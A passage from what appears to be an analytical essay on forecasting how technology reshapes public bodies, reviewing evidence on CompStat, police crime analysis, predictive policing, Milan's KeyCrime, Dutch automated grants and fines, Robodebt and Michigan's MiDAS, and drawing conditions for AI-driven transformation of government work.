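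The departments made some progress on three of the six elements. District commanders felt responsible for knowing about crime in their areas and spent hours reading reports and maps before each meeting, which they had not done before. Crime data became available the next day, whereas the departments had previously reviewed their figures once a year for the FBI. The departments also focused their missions more on crime, most of all in Minneapolis, which set a target of cutting crime by 10% in 2000 and repeated it at roll calls.

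Each of these gains had a limit. Senior officers judged district commanders on whether they had an answer, not on whether it was a good one. No one the researchers spoke to could remember a commander losing a post over poor performance, although everyone thought the meetings were punitive. Accountability also did not extend to patrol officers. Depending on the city, 38% to 47% of them thought that holding officers accountable for crime on their beats was not at all important to their department's CompStat programme. In Lowell, 61% said their supervisor never told them what had happened at the meetings, or did so only every few months.

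The new data arrived quickly but changed decisions less than one might expect. District commanders still read individual reports and relied on their knowledge of people and places. Several said they could map crimes in their heads. Only Minneapolis had daily computer maps, and the researchers saw just one commander there use them often. Commanders had little training in analysis and no trained staff to do it for them. If a cluster of crimes disappeared, the department considered the problem solved and did not ask why.

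The other three elements mostly failed. Lowell's chief wanted to move detectives from headquarters to the districts, but they resisted, and he settled for sending three or four to each district and leaving about 11 at headquarters. None of the departments used CompStat data to divide officers among districts. When a Lowell commander suggested doing so, hardly anyone responded. Tactics stayed traditional with a few exceptions, such as a campaign in Lowell that closed a rooming house where crime was common. At one Lowell meeting about smashed car windows, the deputy chief suggested stopping more drivers for traffic violations, as the department had done before, in the hope of catching someone who would talk.

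The researchers argue that departments adopted the changes that earned them legitimacy and avoided the ones that would disrupt their work. A sharper mission, tough-looking meetings and fast data impressed mayors and newspapers, and departments could add them without changing much else. Moving detectives, shifting officers to where crime was highest and experimenting with tactics would have upset staff, local politicians and the people who expected a patrol car when they called. Willis and colleagues accept that commanders were poorly trained, which could be a simpler explanation for some of the findings, but they point out that commanders also ignored the maps and published research they did have.

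CompStat changed daily police work more in Minneapolis than in Lowell or Newark, and the experience in Minneapolis shows why the other two changed less. The department gave each district new response teams that did not normally answer 911 calls, and it told patrol officers to spend their free time in problem areas picked by the district commander. This gave commanders some of the control over patrol that 911 callers had held. Many officers disliked the change. One complained that "answering 911 calls is not a priority", and others thought it unfair to residents of quieter areas. Only 52% of Minneapolis patrol officers thought that reducing violent crime was very important to their department's CompStat strategy, compared with 77% in Lowell and 82% in Newark.

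### The defenders and the crime figures

William Bratton, who introduced CompStat, defends it by pointing to New York, where he set targets of a 10% cut in crime in his first year and 15% in the next, and crime did fall steeply. He can also point out that he began with a long study of his department's problems, which none of the three departments that copied CompStat did. The weak copies are therefore poor evidence against the original, though they are a good guide to what usually happens when a department adopts a famous system from elsewhere.

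Mark Moore, a Harvard scholar of public management, replied to the national survey in *Sizing Up Compstat* (2003), whose subtitle calls the system an important administrative innovation. The three-department study partly supports him, since commanders who used to review crime once a year were now preparing to answer questions about it every week or two. By Colton's test, this is a small shift in power, even if patrol officers never noticed it.

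The effect on crime is much harder to establish. Willis and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Jeffrey Fagan and others that found that gun homicides in New York fell soon after CompStat began. At about the same time, the city had also hired more police, started arresting people for minor offences and targeted illegal guns, and the study could not separate the effects. The US National Research Council concluded in 2004 that the evidence was not reliable enough to say that CompStat reduces crime. In *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?* (2005), Richard Rosenfeld and colleagues compared New York with other large cities and found that its fall in homicide was not significantly different from theirs once they allowed for other conditions. CompStat might still have reduced homicide, but by too little for that comparison to detect.

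CompStat delivered information faster, but using crime figures to judge commanders also gave them a reason to make the figures less accurate. The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired New York commanders, and more than 100 said that pressure to show lower crime had led to manipulation, such as recording serious offences as minor ones. A committee appointed by the police commissioner reported in 2013 that misclassified reports had an appreciable effect on some of the city's crime rates. However, the legal scholar Franklin Zimring checked police figures for homicide and car theft against health department and insurance records and found that the long decline in crime was real.

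### Counting adopters as converts

The 1999 survey suggests that CompStat had changed far fewer than a third of the larger American police agencies. Of every 100 agencies, about 33 had CompStat, and in about 22 of those a commander who did not know the crime patterns risked being replaced. But 46.3% of agencies without CompStat had the same rule, so about 15 of the 33 would probably have had it anyway. CompStat may therefore have made commanders' jobs less secure in about seven agencies in 100. By the same calculation, it may have affected freedom to choose tactics in about one in 100.

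Even seven may be too many. Departments that were already strict with their commanders may have been more likely to adopt CompStat, and Willis and colleagues found that the threat of removal could exist without anyone losing a post. But seven would be too low if some departments adopted the same accountability without calling it CompStat. The survey was also done only five years after CompStat began, and the fieldwork two to five years after the three departments adopted it. Police radio took about four decades to shift authority, so these studies were too early to rule out slow reorganisation.

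Colton's surveys have a similar problem. They counted a department as a user of resource allocation if it stored crime figures on a computer, whether or not the figures ever affected where its officers went. The remedy in both cases is to compare what adopters and non-adopters do. To learn what AI is doing to police forces in 2026, for example, a forecaster could ask forces with and without an AI system who decides where patrols go.

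## Past cases: crime analysis and predictive policing

Lum and colleagues studied two police departments, which allows a comparison between one that had used advanced crime analysis for about ten years and one that had only just begun. Crime analysis means searching records of crimes, calls and offenders for patterns that police can act on. The researchers interviewed 241 people and surveyed every officer. They received 529 replies from one department and 674 from the other, about two officers in five, so the results may miss officers who had no strong views on computers.

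Avalon and Greenvale are pseudonyms for the departments. Avalon polices a wealthy suburban county with little crime. Its officers wrote reports on paper until 2010, when it installed a system that let them file reports from their cars. Greenvale polices a city with more crime. It computerised its reports in the late 1990s and developed its crime analysis system in 2002. The table gives the share of patrol officers in each department who said they used these systems often or very often for each purpose.

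| Purpose | Avalon | Greenvale |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the history of a person or place before answering a call | 69% | 64% |
| Locating suspects and wanted people | 46% | 73% |
| Deciding how to respond to a crime problem | 18% | 48% |
| Deciding where to patrol between calls | 15% | 50% |
| Giving residents information unrelated to a call | 11% | 29% |

In both departments, officers mostly turned to the computer once they had a call, a suspect or a car to deal with. The departments differed most in what officers did between calls, and the researchers suggest several reasons. Greenvale's system worked better. There, 74% of patrol officers found the system easy to use, against 27% in Avalon, where 86% said it created extra work. Avalon's wireless connection sometimes failed and officers lost their reports. Traffic citations there dropped after the new system arrived, and some officers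 said writing them "wasn't worth it". Greenvale's officers had also had more than a decade to get used to computerised reports, while Avalon's had to learn new crime codes and new software at the same time.

In Greenvale, 51% of supervisors and commanders often used the systems to decide what to do about crime trends, compared with 34% in Avalon, where managers more often used them to monitor their officers.

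Two departments are too few to show how much each of these reasons mattered, but the forecast depends on it. If ease of use explains most of the gap, better software could close it within a few years. If the gap depends on what commanders ask for, even excellent software could change little until they ask for something else.

The gap may also be smaller than the survey suggests. Greenvale's analysts said that officers and detectives mostly asked for names, vehicles or criminal histories to help solve a case, and that officers asked less often about trends or hot spots. Some patrol officers complained of having to "fight dots with cops", meaning commanders sent them to question people at hot spots without explaining why. Lum and colleagues suspect that when the survey asked about preventing crime, many officers thought of checking up on people.

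Detectives got more out of the systems. One in Greenvale said that a couple of people could now collect in a few days the facts that would once have taken a whole homicide team weeks. The detective's job stayed the same, but part of it went much faster.

### Three tests of results

Officers' opinions cannot show whether any of this reduced crime or solved more cases. Koper, Lum and colleagues ran three tests in the same two departments and reported them in *Realizing the Potential of Technology in Policing* (2015).

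The simplest study compared Avalon's crime and arrest figures for the three years before its new records system with the three years after, and found no consistent change. Arrests per robbery rose by a third in one year, while arrests per serious assault fell. The researchers had only annual totals and no comparison county, so they could have detected only a large effect.

The second test was a randomised experiment. The researchers picked 18 small places with a lot of crime and calls in one Avalon district, mostly apartment complexes, shopping centres and car parks. They sorted these into nine similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for extra patrols over 11 weeks in autumn 2012. The nine officers on these patrols carried a checklist with tips on the back for searching the records for past incidents at an address and people linked to it.

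The officers most often ran number plates, on 66% of visits, and looked up recent calls on 14%. The department's computer systems led them to wanted people or vehicles on two of the 168 visits.

Reported crime fell 11% in the patrolled places relative to the others, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell 24% in the four places that got the most patrol time. When the researchers split those four by how often officers had used the technology, they found that crime fell 42% in the two places with the least use and did not fall in the two with the most. Two places per group is very few, and the researchers did not assign the use of technology at random. Officers probably run more plates in busy places, where a patrol may have less effect anyway. Or officers who are busy with a screen may talk to fewer people. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that the technology made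 the patrols more effective.

The third test was in Greenvale, where analysts had helped design an internal website modelled on social media, which Koper and colleagues call the W-System. Detectives, analysts and patrol officers were supposed to post information about robberies and comment on each other's posts. The department trained about 120 patrol officers to use it, but only 13 of them ever looked at it and none posted anything. Robbery detectives did use it regularly, but mainly as a replacement for their existing log for passing cases between shifts.

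Police were about as likely to solve a robbery after the W-System's launch as before it. When the researchers compared all robberies from the two periods, leaving out those solved the same day, the chance of solving one within a year had gone from 24% to 21%. Allowing for the type of robbery, there was virtually no change. Police did solve 49% of the robberies that detectives entered into the system and only 18% of the others, but this comparison is misleading because detectives often entered a case when they already had a suspect or had made an arrest. Detectives and analysts had worked well together before the W-System website existed, and using it meant entering the same information twice.

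### Computers in thousands of departments

Two departments are too few to show what usually happens. In *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Garicano and Heaton (2007) matched a US survey of police agencies, repeated every few years from 1987 to 2003, to FBI figures on crimes and arrests. About 8,600 agencies appear in the data at least once. They scored each agency from 0 to 1 by how many of nine police tasks, such as dispatch and keeping arrest records, it did with computers. The average score rose from 0.11 to 0.64.

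Their main method compares each agency with itself over time and removes changes common to all agencies in a given year, so a department that was always well run does not make computers look effective just because it bought them early. By this method, computers had no clear link to clearance rates (the share of reported crimes for which police make an arrest). Recorded offences rose by about 10% when agencies began keeping records on computers. The rise was in crimes such as theft, which often go unrecorded, and not in homicide or car theft, which nearly always reach the police. Better records can therefore make a department look less effective.

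The organisations did change. An agency whose score rose by the average amount took on roughly 3% to 5% more staff than it otherwise would have, and gave recruits some 50 to 110 more hours of training. Garicano and Heaton think computers probably caused these changes, which remained after they controlled for budgets, population growth and earlier trends. This is a difficult case for forecasters who expect work and results to change together, because computers made departments bigger and more complicated without making them noticeably better at solving crimes.

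The economists then asked whether computers improve policing when a department reorganises around them. They looked for agencies that combined five practices: computerised crime analysis, problem-solving, the use of results to set priorities and judge performance, assigning officers to areas, and hiring better-educated officers. Agencies with elements of all five in at least half of the surveys from 1997 to 2003 had somewhat less crime, and their clearance rates were about 2.2 percentage points higher, a tenth above the average of 22%. None of the practices had a reliable effect by itself.

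Garicano and Heaton call the combination CompStat, but they identified it by what agencies reported doing, so a department could not qualify just by adopting the name. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that computers alone did little. The survey asked about most of these practices only from 1997, so they had to compare different agencies with one another. A department with an excellent chief might adopt all five practices and also solve more crimes for other reasons. They call this result "only suggestive", though they kept both findings in the published version (Garicano and Heaton 2010).

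### Predictive policing in the United States

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crimes will happen, or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. It spread quickly. *Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) cites a 2012 survey of more than 500 American agencies in which 38% said they were using it and another 22% planned to by 2017.

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of the research organisation RAND, describes a randomised trial of predictive policing in Shreveport, Louisiana. For seven months in 2012, three police districts received computer forecasts of the blocks most likely to have a property crime, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Property crime did not fall significantly more in the districts with forecasts. However, commanders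 did not hold the planned monthly meetings to decide how to respond to the predictions. Six districts were also too few to detect a modest effect.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people by their estimated risk of being involved in gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot, which listed 426 people. The department wanted to prevent shootings but gave its district commanders little guidance on what to do with the names. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who were not on it. But police were nearly three times as likely to arrest them for a shooting, which suggests that officers used the list to find suspects.

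For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years in Los Angeles observing and interviewing 75 people. One programme gave people points for things like a violent record or gang membership, and another point each time an officer stopped and questioned them. A high score encouraged officers to stop someone, which raised the score further. Much of this formalised judgements that officers had always made, but Brayne also found that automatic alerts let the police follow far more people than before, and that police databases now included people who had never had any contact with the police. Some officers resisted the technology, particularly when it recorded their own locations.

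Chicago dropped its list in 2019. Los Angeles ended its points programme the same year, after an official audit criticised how inconsistently it selected people. In 2020 Los Angeles also gave up its software for predicting where crimes would occur, a decision the police chief blamed on budget cuts during the pandemic. Civil liberties groups had campaigned against both Los Angeles programmes. A police department may therefore cancel a system because it is unpopular, unfair or expensive, so the cancellation alone is weak evidence of whether the predictions were accurate.

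The software has been fairly accurate. According to Mastrobuoni, PredPol, a widely used program, predicted crimes better than the police's own analysts in a randomised experiment by Mohler et al. (2015). Two of the researchers had helped to found the company that sells PredPol, which is a reason for some caution. Acting on the predictions is harder. Mohler et al. consider one to two hours of patrol a day in hot spots realistic for many agencies, but in Avalon's experiment a typical hot spot got 42 minutes a week.

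### Milan

The best evidence that such software can work comes from Milan, where two police forces, the Polizia and the Carabinieri, both patrol. In January 2008 the Polizia fully introduced a program called KeyCrime. Mario Venturi, one of its own officers, had written it in his spare time after noticing that the same robbers struck repeatedly and used the same methods. KeyCrime covers only robberies of businesses. It links those that the same group seems to have committed, and the Polizia tell their patrols what type of business the group tends to rob, in which neighbourhood and at what time of day. The Carabinieri kept patrolling in the traditional way.

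The Polizia might solve more robberies simply because they are the better force, and Mastrobuoni addressed this in two ways. First, the forces change places among Milan's three sectors about every six hours, so which force handles a particular robbery is largely a matter of luck. Second, the KeyCrime software has no information about a group when it commits its first robbery. The two forces were equally good at solving first robberies, but the Polizia were 8 percentage points more likely to make an arrest for a group's later ones. This is a large difference, given that the two forces together solved only 14% of all the robberies.

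A delay in the procedure provided another check. The Polizia waited about a day before interviewing victims, so their predictions did not account for a robbery on the day it happened. Their advantage appeared only after the predictions were updated. Mastrobuoni also found that Milan's bank robberies, which had been rising, began to fall relative to those in other large Italian cities at about the time the program started. That evidence is weaker, because other changes in Milan in early 2008 could have caused the fall.

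The study cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the people who ran it, but it is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

These robberies suited the software for several reasons. Among offenders whom the data linked to more than one robbery, 60% committed the next within a week and 85% within a month. In a typical month about 13 groups were active, few enough for patrols to look out for each. Victims saw the robbers and could describe them. In Project Syndicate's *Do Algorithms Help to Reduce Crime?*, Mastrobuoni doubts that police could link offenders to crimes as easily where offenders have less contact with victims and there is less camera footage, and adds that criminals may become less predictable as the software spreads.

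### When analysis changed the work

The Milan patrols already drove around looking for robbers, and they used KeyCrime to decide where and when to look, so they did not have to learn a new job. Greenvale's detectives accepted crime analysis for a similar reason. In both cases the software helped people do something they were already trying to do, so they had no reason to resist it.

Where managers hoped officers would work differently, software alone was not enough. Avalon's officers had printed instructions for studying the problems of a place, but ran number plates instead. The exception was Greenvale's specialist unit, whose officers were trained in problem-solving and thought of prevention as good police work. Garicano and Heaton's finding on a combination of five practices also suggests that software alone is not enough, although it cannot show which of the practices matter most.

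So a forecaster could ask whether staff already want what a new system produces. If a benefits office buys an AI tool that finds the payslip missing from a claim, clerks will probably use it within weeks, because they now spend hours looking for payslips. If the tool instead identifies claimants who are likely to fall into debt next year and suggests calling them, the clerks have no time set aside for the calls and no manager who counts them. How the office handles training, workloads and targets would then probably matter more than how good the tool is. This rule comes from a handful of past cases, so a forecaster should check it against new ones.

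Milan is also hard to place among the three patterns. Patrol officers kept their tasks and authority, as in absorption, but within a few years the Polizia were catching many more repeat robbers, which fits the definition of fast transformation as a change in what an institution achieves. That label is defensible for robberies of businesses but not for the Polizia as a whole, because KeyCrime did not affect most of their work. Forecasters therefore have to specify how much of an institution's work a change must affect to count as transformation.

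### What a failed product proves

The results in Shreveport, Chicago and Los Angeles do not prove that all predictive policing will fail, or that AI will not change policing. A program can show no effect because its crime forecasts are wrong, because nobody acts on correct forecasts, because acting on them doesn't prevent crime, or because the trial is too small to detect the crime it prevents. The Shreveport results don't show which of these happened, although the missing meetings make the second likely.

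An example with invented numbers shows how much a failed trial should count as evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that software of this kind can or cannot reduce crime. Suppose also that 70% of trials would find nothing even if the software can work, because departments use it badly or the trial is small, and that useless software would appear to succeed in 5% of trials. One failed trial should then lower the forecaster's confidence that the software can work from 50% to about 42%, and three independent failures should lower it to about 29%. A single success after that should raise it to about 71%. A failure changes the estimate less than a success does because most trials would fail whether or not the software can work.

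The failures still matter despite the success in Milan. The 71% is the probability that such software can work at all. A forecaster predicting what will happen in a typical police department next year needs to know how often the software works when departments buy it, and every failure counts in full toward that estimate. In the invented example, the forecaster has seen one success in four trials and has assumed from the start that even good software succeeds in only three trials out of ten.

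How relevant a failure is to later products depends on its cause. If the forecasts were inaccurate, a better model may solve the problem, and a result from 2012 is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. But a more accurate model would not have helped if commanders did not hold the meetings where they were supposed to act on the forecasts.

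## Checking the sample: public bodies that technology did change

Nearly all the cases so far come from policing, and a forecaster who relied only on them would expect most public bodies to absorb advanced AI. But patrol officers are scattered across a city and their supervisors rarely see how they handle people, whereas two clerks with the same file in a tax, grants or benefits office should reach the same answer.

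In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) examined two such offices in the Netherlands and found that computers had completely changed them. They borrow the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion over what each one gets. In a street-level bureaucracy, these employees decide cases and computers at most keep the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff work through software that proposes or makes most of the decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design and manage the systems or answer questions and complaints.

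The argument covers only large "decision-making factories", which process thousands of cases under a legal framework. Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether teaching, nursing and policing will change in the same way.

### Dutch student grants and traffic fines

The Dutch education ministry once treated a student grant as a favour. Officials judged whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Occasionally the head of the department saw an applicant arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

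The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step forced it to standardise the step before, because printed decisions needed fixed categories, which in turn needed fixed questions. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each student grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the officials who had awarded the grants. By the time Bovens and Zouridis wrote, students were entering their own data, the form processors were disappearing too, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

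That took more than 30 years, which makes it slow reorganisation. Dutch traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 the officer who stopped a speeding driver, the public prosecutor and finally a judge could each be lenient. These offices had computerised their records since the late 1970s without much effect on how they judged cases. In 1990 the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced one information system for the whole chain. Cameras photographed number plates, police staff sent the data to a new collection agency, and its computers turned them into fixed fines. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, but few did, and the new law no longer let the prosecutor reduce a fine even if a road sign had been missing.

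The Dutch traffic offices absorbed computers for about a decade, but the decisions moved to software almost as soon as the law changed. A forecaster watching only the technology would have had no warning of that shift.

Some discretion survived in both cases, but it moved to the people who wrote the software. They had to decide, for example, how to turn the rules on students' travel expenses into a formula, and a court later rejected their version. Unlike an official's bias against one applicant, a mistaken formula applies to everyone until somebody challenges it.

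Decisions may well have improved. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study of comparable agencies by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (software that applies encoded rules) fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. This is the closest of these cases to a measured success, although Bovens and Zouridis do not give the size of the gain. Legal quality is only one part of service, however, and the grants agency had to reorganise around 1996, partly because many students were complaining and staff disliked their conveyor-belt jobs.

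### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had for years compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was a reason to investigate. Compliance officers took the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records.

The scheme later known as Robodebt removed most of this work. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated it, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the commission's account. The government approved the scheme in 2015 to check 866,857 possible overpayments. Officials wanted most cases handled entirely online, because the predicted savings depended on involving as few staff as possible.

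The software treated the employer's figure as correct unless the recipient gave evidence against it. If the recipient did not reply, or did not explain the mismatch, it spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and then truthfully reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other half. The tax office has a record of $26,000 for the year. Divided by 26 fortnights, this comes to $1,000 each, so the software counts $1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight she was out of work, and the department demands money back. Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax data did not show this, so recipients had to find it themselves, sometimes from payslips five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips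 for six months.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as compliance officers used to review in a year. Its pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The 76% is not an error rate, since averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay. But the government later accepted that debts based on averaging alone had no proper legal basis.

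Ending the scheme took almost three more years. The department paused it in January 2017 after newspapers reported obviously wrong debts, but resumed it when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in April that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the original cabinet proposal in 2015. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued. It ended in November 2019, after Deanna Amato, a recipient, took a test case to the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law.

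By then Robodebt had run for more than four years. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The package of measures that included it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

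Robodebt meets the definition of fast transformation, because within about two years software was making decisions that compliance officers used to make. It also shows that a forecast question needs to specify whether a change must last. "Will software decide most of these debts by December 2018?" would have resolved yes, but the same question about December 2020 would have resolved no.

### Michigan's unemployment agency

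In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Michigan Public (2015) reported that it replaced human adjudicators, and state officials said at the time that it was saving money and rooting out fraud.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015, and that when the state reviewed some of them, 93% were wrong. That rate doesn't apply to all 53,633, because it covers only cases the computer decided by itself (Associated Press, 2017). According to Government Technology, the agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period without human backup, which implies that it had reviewed roughly 21,500 such cases. It was also reviewing another 28,000 fraud findings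 in which staff had played some part, where the error rate was lower but still significant.

This seems to contradict the Dutch finding that errors cluster where software and officials share a decision, but the tasks were different. Groothuis and Svensson studied software that applied rules to facts. Michigan's system had to judge whether someone had deliberately misled the agency, which is hard to infer from a mismatch between two records. Administrative judges also traced some of the accusations to faults in the new system's data.

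Appeals were supposed to catch such mistakes, but FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports a backlog of more than 26,000 cases by April 2015. Fully automatic fraud decisions stopped in August 2015, after 22 months, and the agency said that employees would double-check the system's findings. In 2017 the state agreed to sweeping reforms, and it later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan. The software therefore remained in use for years after it stopped deciding fraud cases on its own.

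The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a less clear case of automation. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything, sometimes over tiny mistakes. An algorithm meant to detect fraud led to thousands of false accusations, but the repayment rules and the officials who enforced them also contributed to the harsh treatment. The number of victims is unsettled. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward and 33,335 of them had been recognised as victims (DutchNews.nl, 2024). In June 2026 NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without being real victims.

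These cases became famous because they went wrong and inquiries followed. Bovens and Zouridis note that the Dutch changes happened without explicit public debate, so similar changes elsewhere may have left little trace. A list of automated agencies compiled from news reports would overrepresent scandals relative to offices where automation worked acceptably.

### A transformation that did not happen

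Such lists also leave out quiet failures. Kraemer and King (2003), in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, describe one from the United States in the 1970s. The federal health and welfare department and many state and local governments paid for "information and referral" systems to link the many public and private agencies that helped people in large cities. Shared data about clients and results were supposed to improve services. Some reformers hoped that agencies would then merge or accept central budgets, which earlier reforms had failed to achieve.

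Despite huge investments, the local agencies saw no benefit to themselves in the reform. The systems gave nobody the power to make them cooperate, and the reform ended along with the systems. The technology could have worked perfectly without giving the agencies a reason to cooperate or anyone the power to make them.

Business forecasts also got the timing and form of change wrong. In 1958 Leavitt and Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that by the 1980s computers would have eliminated most middle managers and left firms shaped like an hourglass. Kraemer and King report that firms did become leaner and more productive but did not take that shape.

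### Does computing reinforce those in power?

Kraemer and King draw on some 35 years of research, much of it their own, to argue that computing usually strengthens whoever already holds power in an organisation. Senior managers decide what to buy and how to use it. They want better information, more control over resources, and visible evidence that they run things professionally, and few want their own organisation overturned. Computers strengthened the manager in American cities run by a professional manager, and the mayor in cities with a strong elected mayor. Likewise, in studies of middle management, the number of middle managers tended to grow where they controlled decisions about computers and to fall where top managers did, especially when money was short.

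Kraemer and King think managers see what the technology could do and pursue the uses that suit them, contrary to the common reply that managers fail to see its potential. A stronger objection is that their evidence comes mainly from the United States and from the 1960s to the 1980s. They acknowledge both limits and complain that systematic research on the effects of government computing almost stopped after that.

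The reinforcement thesis is a claim about who benefits, not about how much changes. Robodebt changed the work drastically and still fits the thesis, since it gave ministers and senior officials the savings and toughness they wanted at the expense of compliance officers and people on benefits. The thesis also explains why the referral systems failed. They needed cooperation from the agencies that would have lost independence. Dutch traffic fines fit the thesis less well, because prosecutors and judges lost control of routine cases. However, Kraemer and King say that legislation and court decisions change government far more than computers do, and in the Dutch case a new law took the cases away.

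Fountain, in *Prospects for the Virtual State*, explains how the same technology can lead to different results. She distinguishes objective technology, the hardware and software themselves, from enacted technology, the way people in an organisation use them. Laws, habits and professional relationships shape enacted technology. Many agencies put their paper forms on the web as files that people had to download, fill in by hand and fax back, while others redesigned the process. Fountain at first expected the internet to overwhelm such resistance. After studying federal agencies, she concluded that even innovative uses mostly "leave the deep structure of political relationships intact".

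Fountain expects the effects on government to take about a generation, or 25 years. This fits the Dutch student grants and, roughly, police radio, but not Robodebt, which went from proposal to mass letters in about two years. She also argues that agencies bend technology to their existing rules, but Australian officials left the fortnightly income rule in place and used software that ignored it. She doesn't claim that her framework predicts outcomes, so it is of limited use to forecasters, though it can help them decide where to look.

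### What the changed bodies had in common

Bovens and Zouridis name several circumstances that favour the move to system-level bureaucracy, including laws with an if-then structure, large numbers of similar cases, centralisation, and efficiency-minded managers who back the lawyers and system designers. Adding the failures gives a short list of conditions:

- The rules are explicit, so that the law states what follows from which facts and does not leave an official to weigh competing interests.
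- The data are complete, meaning that the agency has the exact facts the rule mentions.
- One body owns the process and can redesign it from application to decision.
- The law allows the software's result to stand as the decision.
- Somebody outside the office, such as a finance ministry or a growing queue of applicants, presses for change.

| Case | Explicit rules | Complete data | One owner | Legal authority | Outside pressure | Result |
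|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch student grants | Yes, by 1986 | Increasingly | Yes | Yes | Yes, more applicants | Lasting change over 30 years |
| Dutch traffic fines | Yes | Yes, for speeding | Yes, from 1990 | Yes, from 1990 | Unclear | Lasting change, rapid after 1990 |
| Robodebt | Yes, but the software broke them | No | Mostly | No | Yes, budget savings | Rapid change, ended after four years |
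| Michigan fraud decisions | No, for intent | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes, costs and fraud | Rapid change, ended after 22 months |
| US referral systems | No | No | No | No | Yes, federal money | No lasting change |
| Police patrol | Few | No | No | Mostly with the officer | Varied | Mostly absorption or slow change |

Outside pressure appears in both the successes and the failures, so it is a better guide to whether an agency will attempt a change than to whether the change will last. The two rapid failures had an owner able to push the system through, but not the data to do it correctly. Legal authority matters in a similar way, since Robodebt showed that an agency can automate decisions for years without it and then have a court undo everything at once. Scandals may also lead to stricter requirements for later projects. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that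 Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to appeal and rules open to independent experts, and a body to audit the systems.

Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and it is easier to fit a list to known outcomes than to predict new ones. Forecasters should therefore use the list to help choose past cases, not as a formula.

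### Choosing a reference class for a particular agency

It is usually more useful to forecast a single process than a whole agency. An imaginary national benefits office might consider AI for three jobs. The first is checking claimants' incomes against monthly payroll records, where there is a long backlog and a statute allows automatic decisions. This job meets all five conditions, so the Dutch grants and fines are the natural reference class. The second is accusing people of fraud, which requires a judgement about intent. Michigan and Robodebt are closer matches here, and the forecaster should expect quick adoption with a serious chance of reversal. The third is assessing whether a disability prevents someone from working, often through an interview. Officials doing this weigh incomplete evidence about one person, as patrol officers do, so the police cases are a better guide.

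The match is often uncertain. Suppose the forecaster does not know whether the payroll records cover people with several jobs. The chance that software will be deciding most income checks within five years might be 40% if the records are complete and 10% if they are not (these figures are invented). A forecaster who thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the records are complete should say 30%, which is two-thirds of 40% plus one-third of 10%. Asking the agency about its records could change that estimate more than reading another study of police computers.

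All these systems followed fixed rules written by programmers, and advanced AI may weaken two of the conditions. A model that reads payslips, letters and medical notes can supply facts that no database held, and it can apply a vaguely worded rule that nobody managed to turn into code. Whether it is accurate enough has to be judged task by task. An office that still uses clerks because its evidence arrives as scanned letters might join the faster class within a few years. The other three conditions depend on people and law. If a statute requires a named official to make each decision, a better model does not remove that requirement, so the forecast depends on whether the legislature will change the law.

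## Reading the forecasts of fast change by AI

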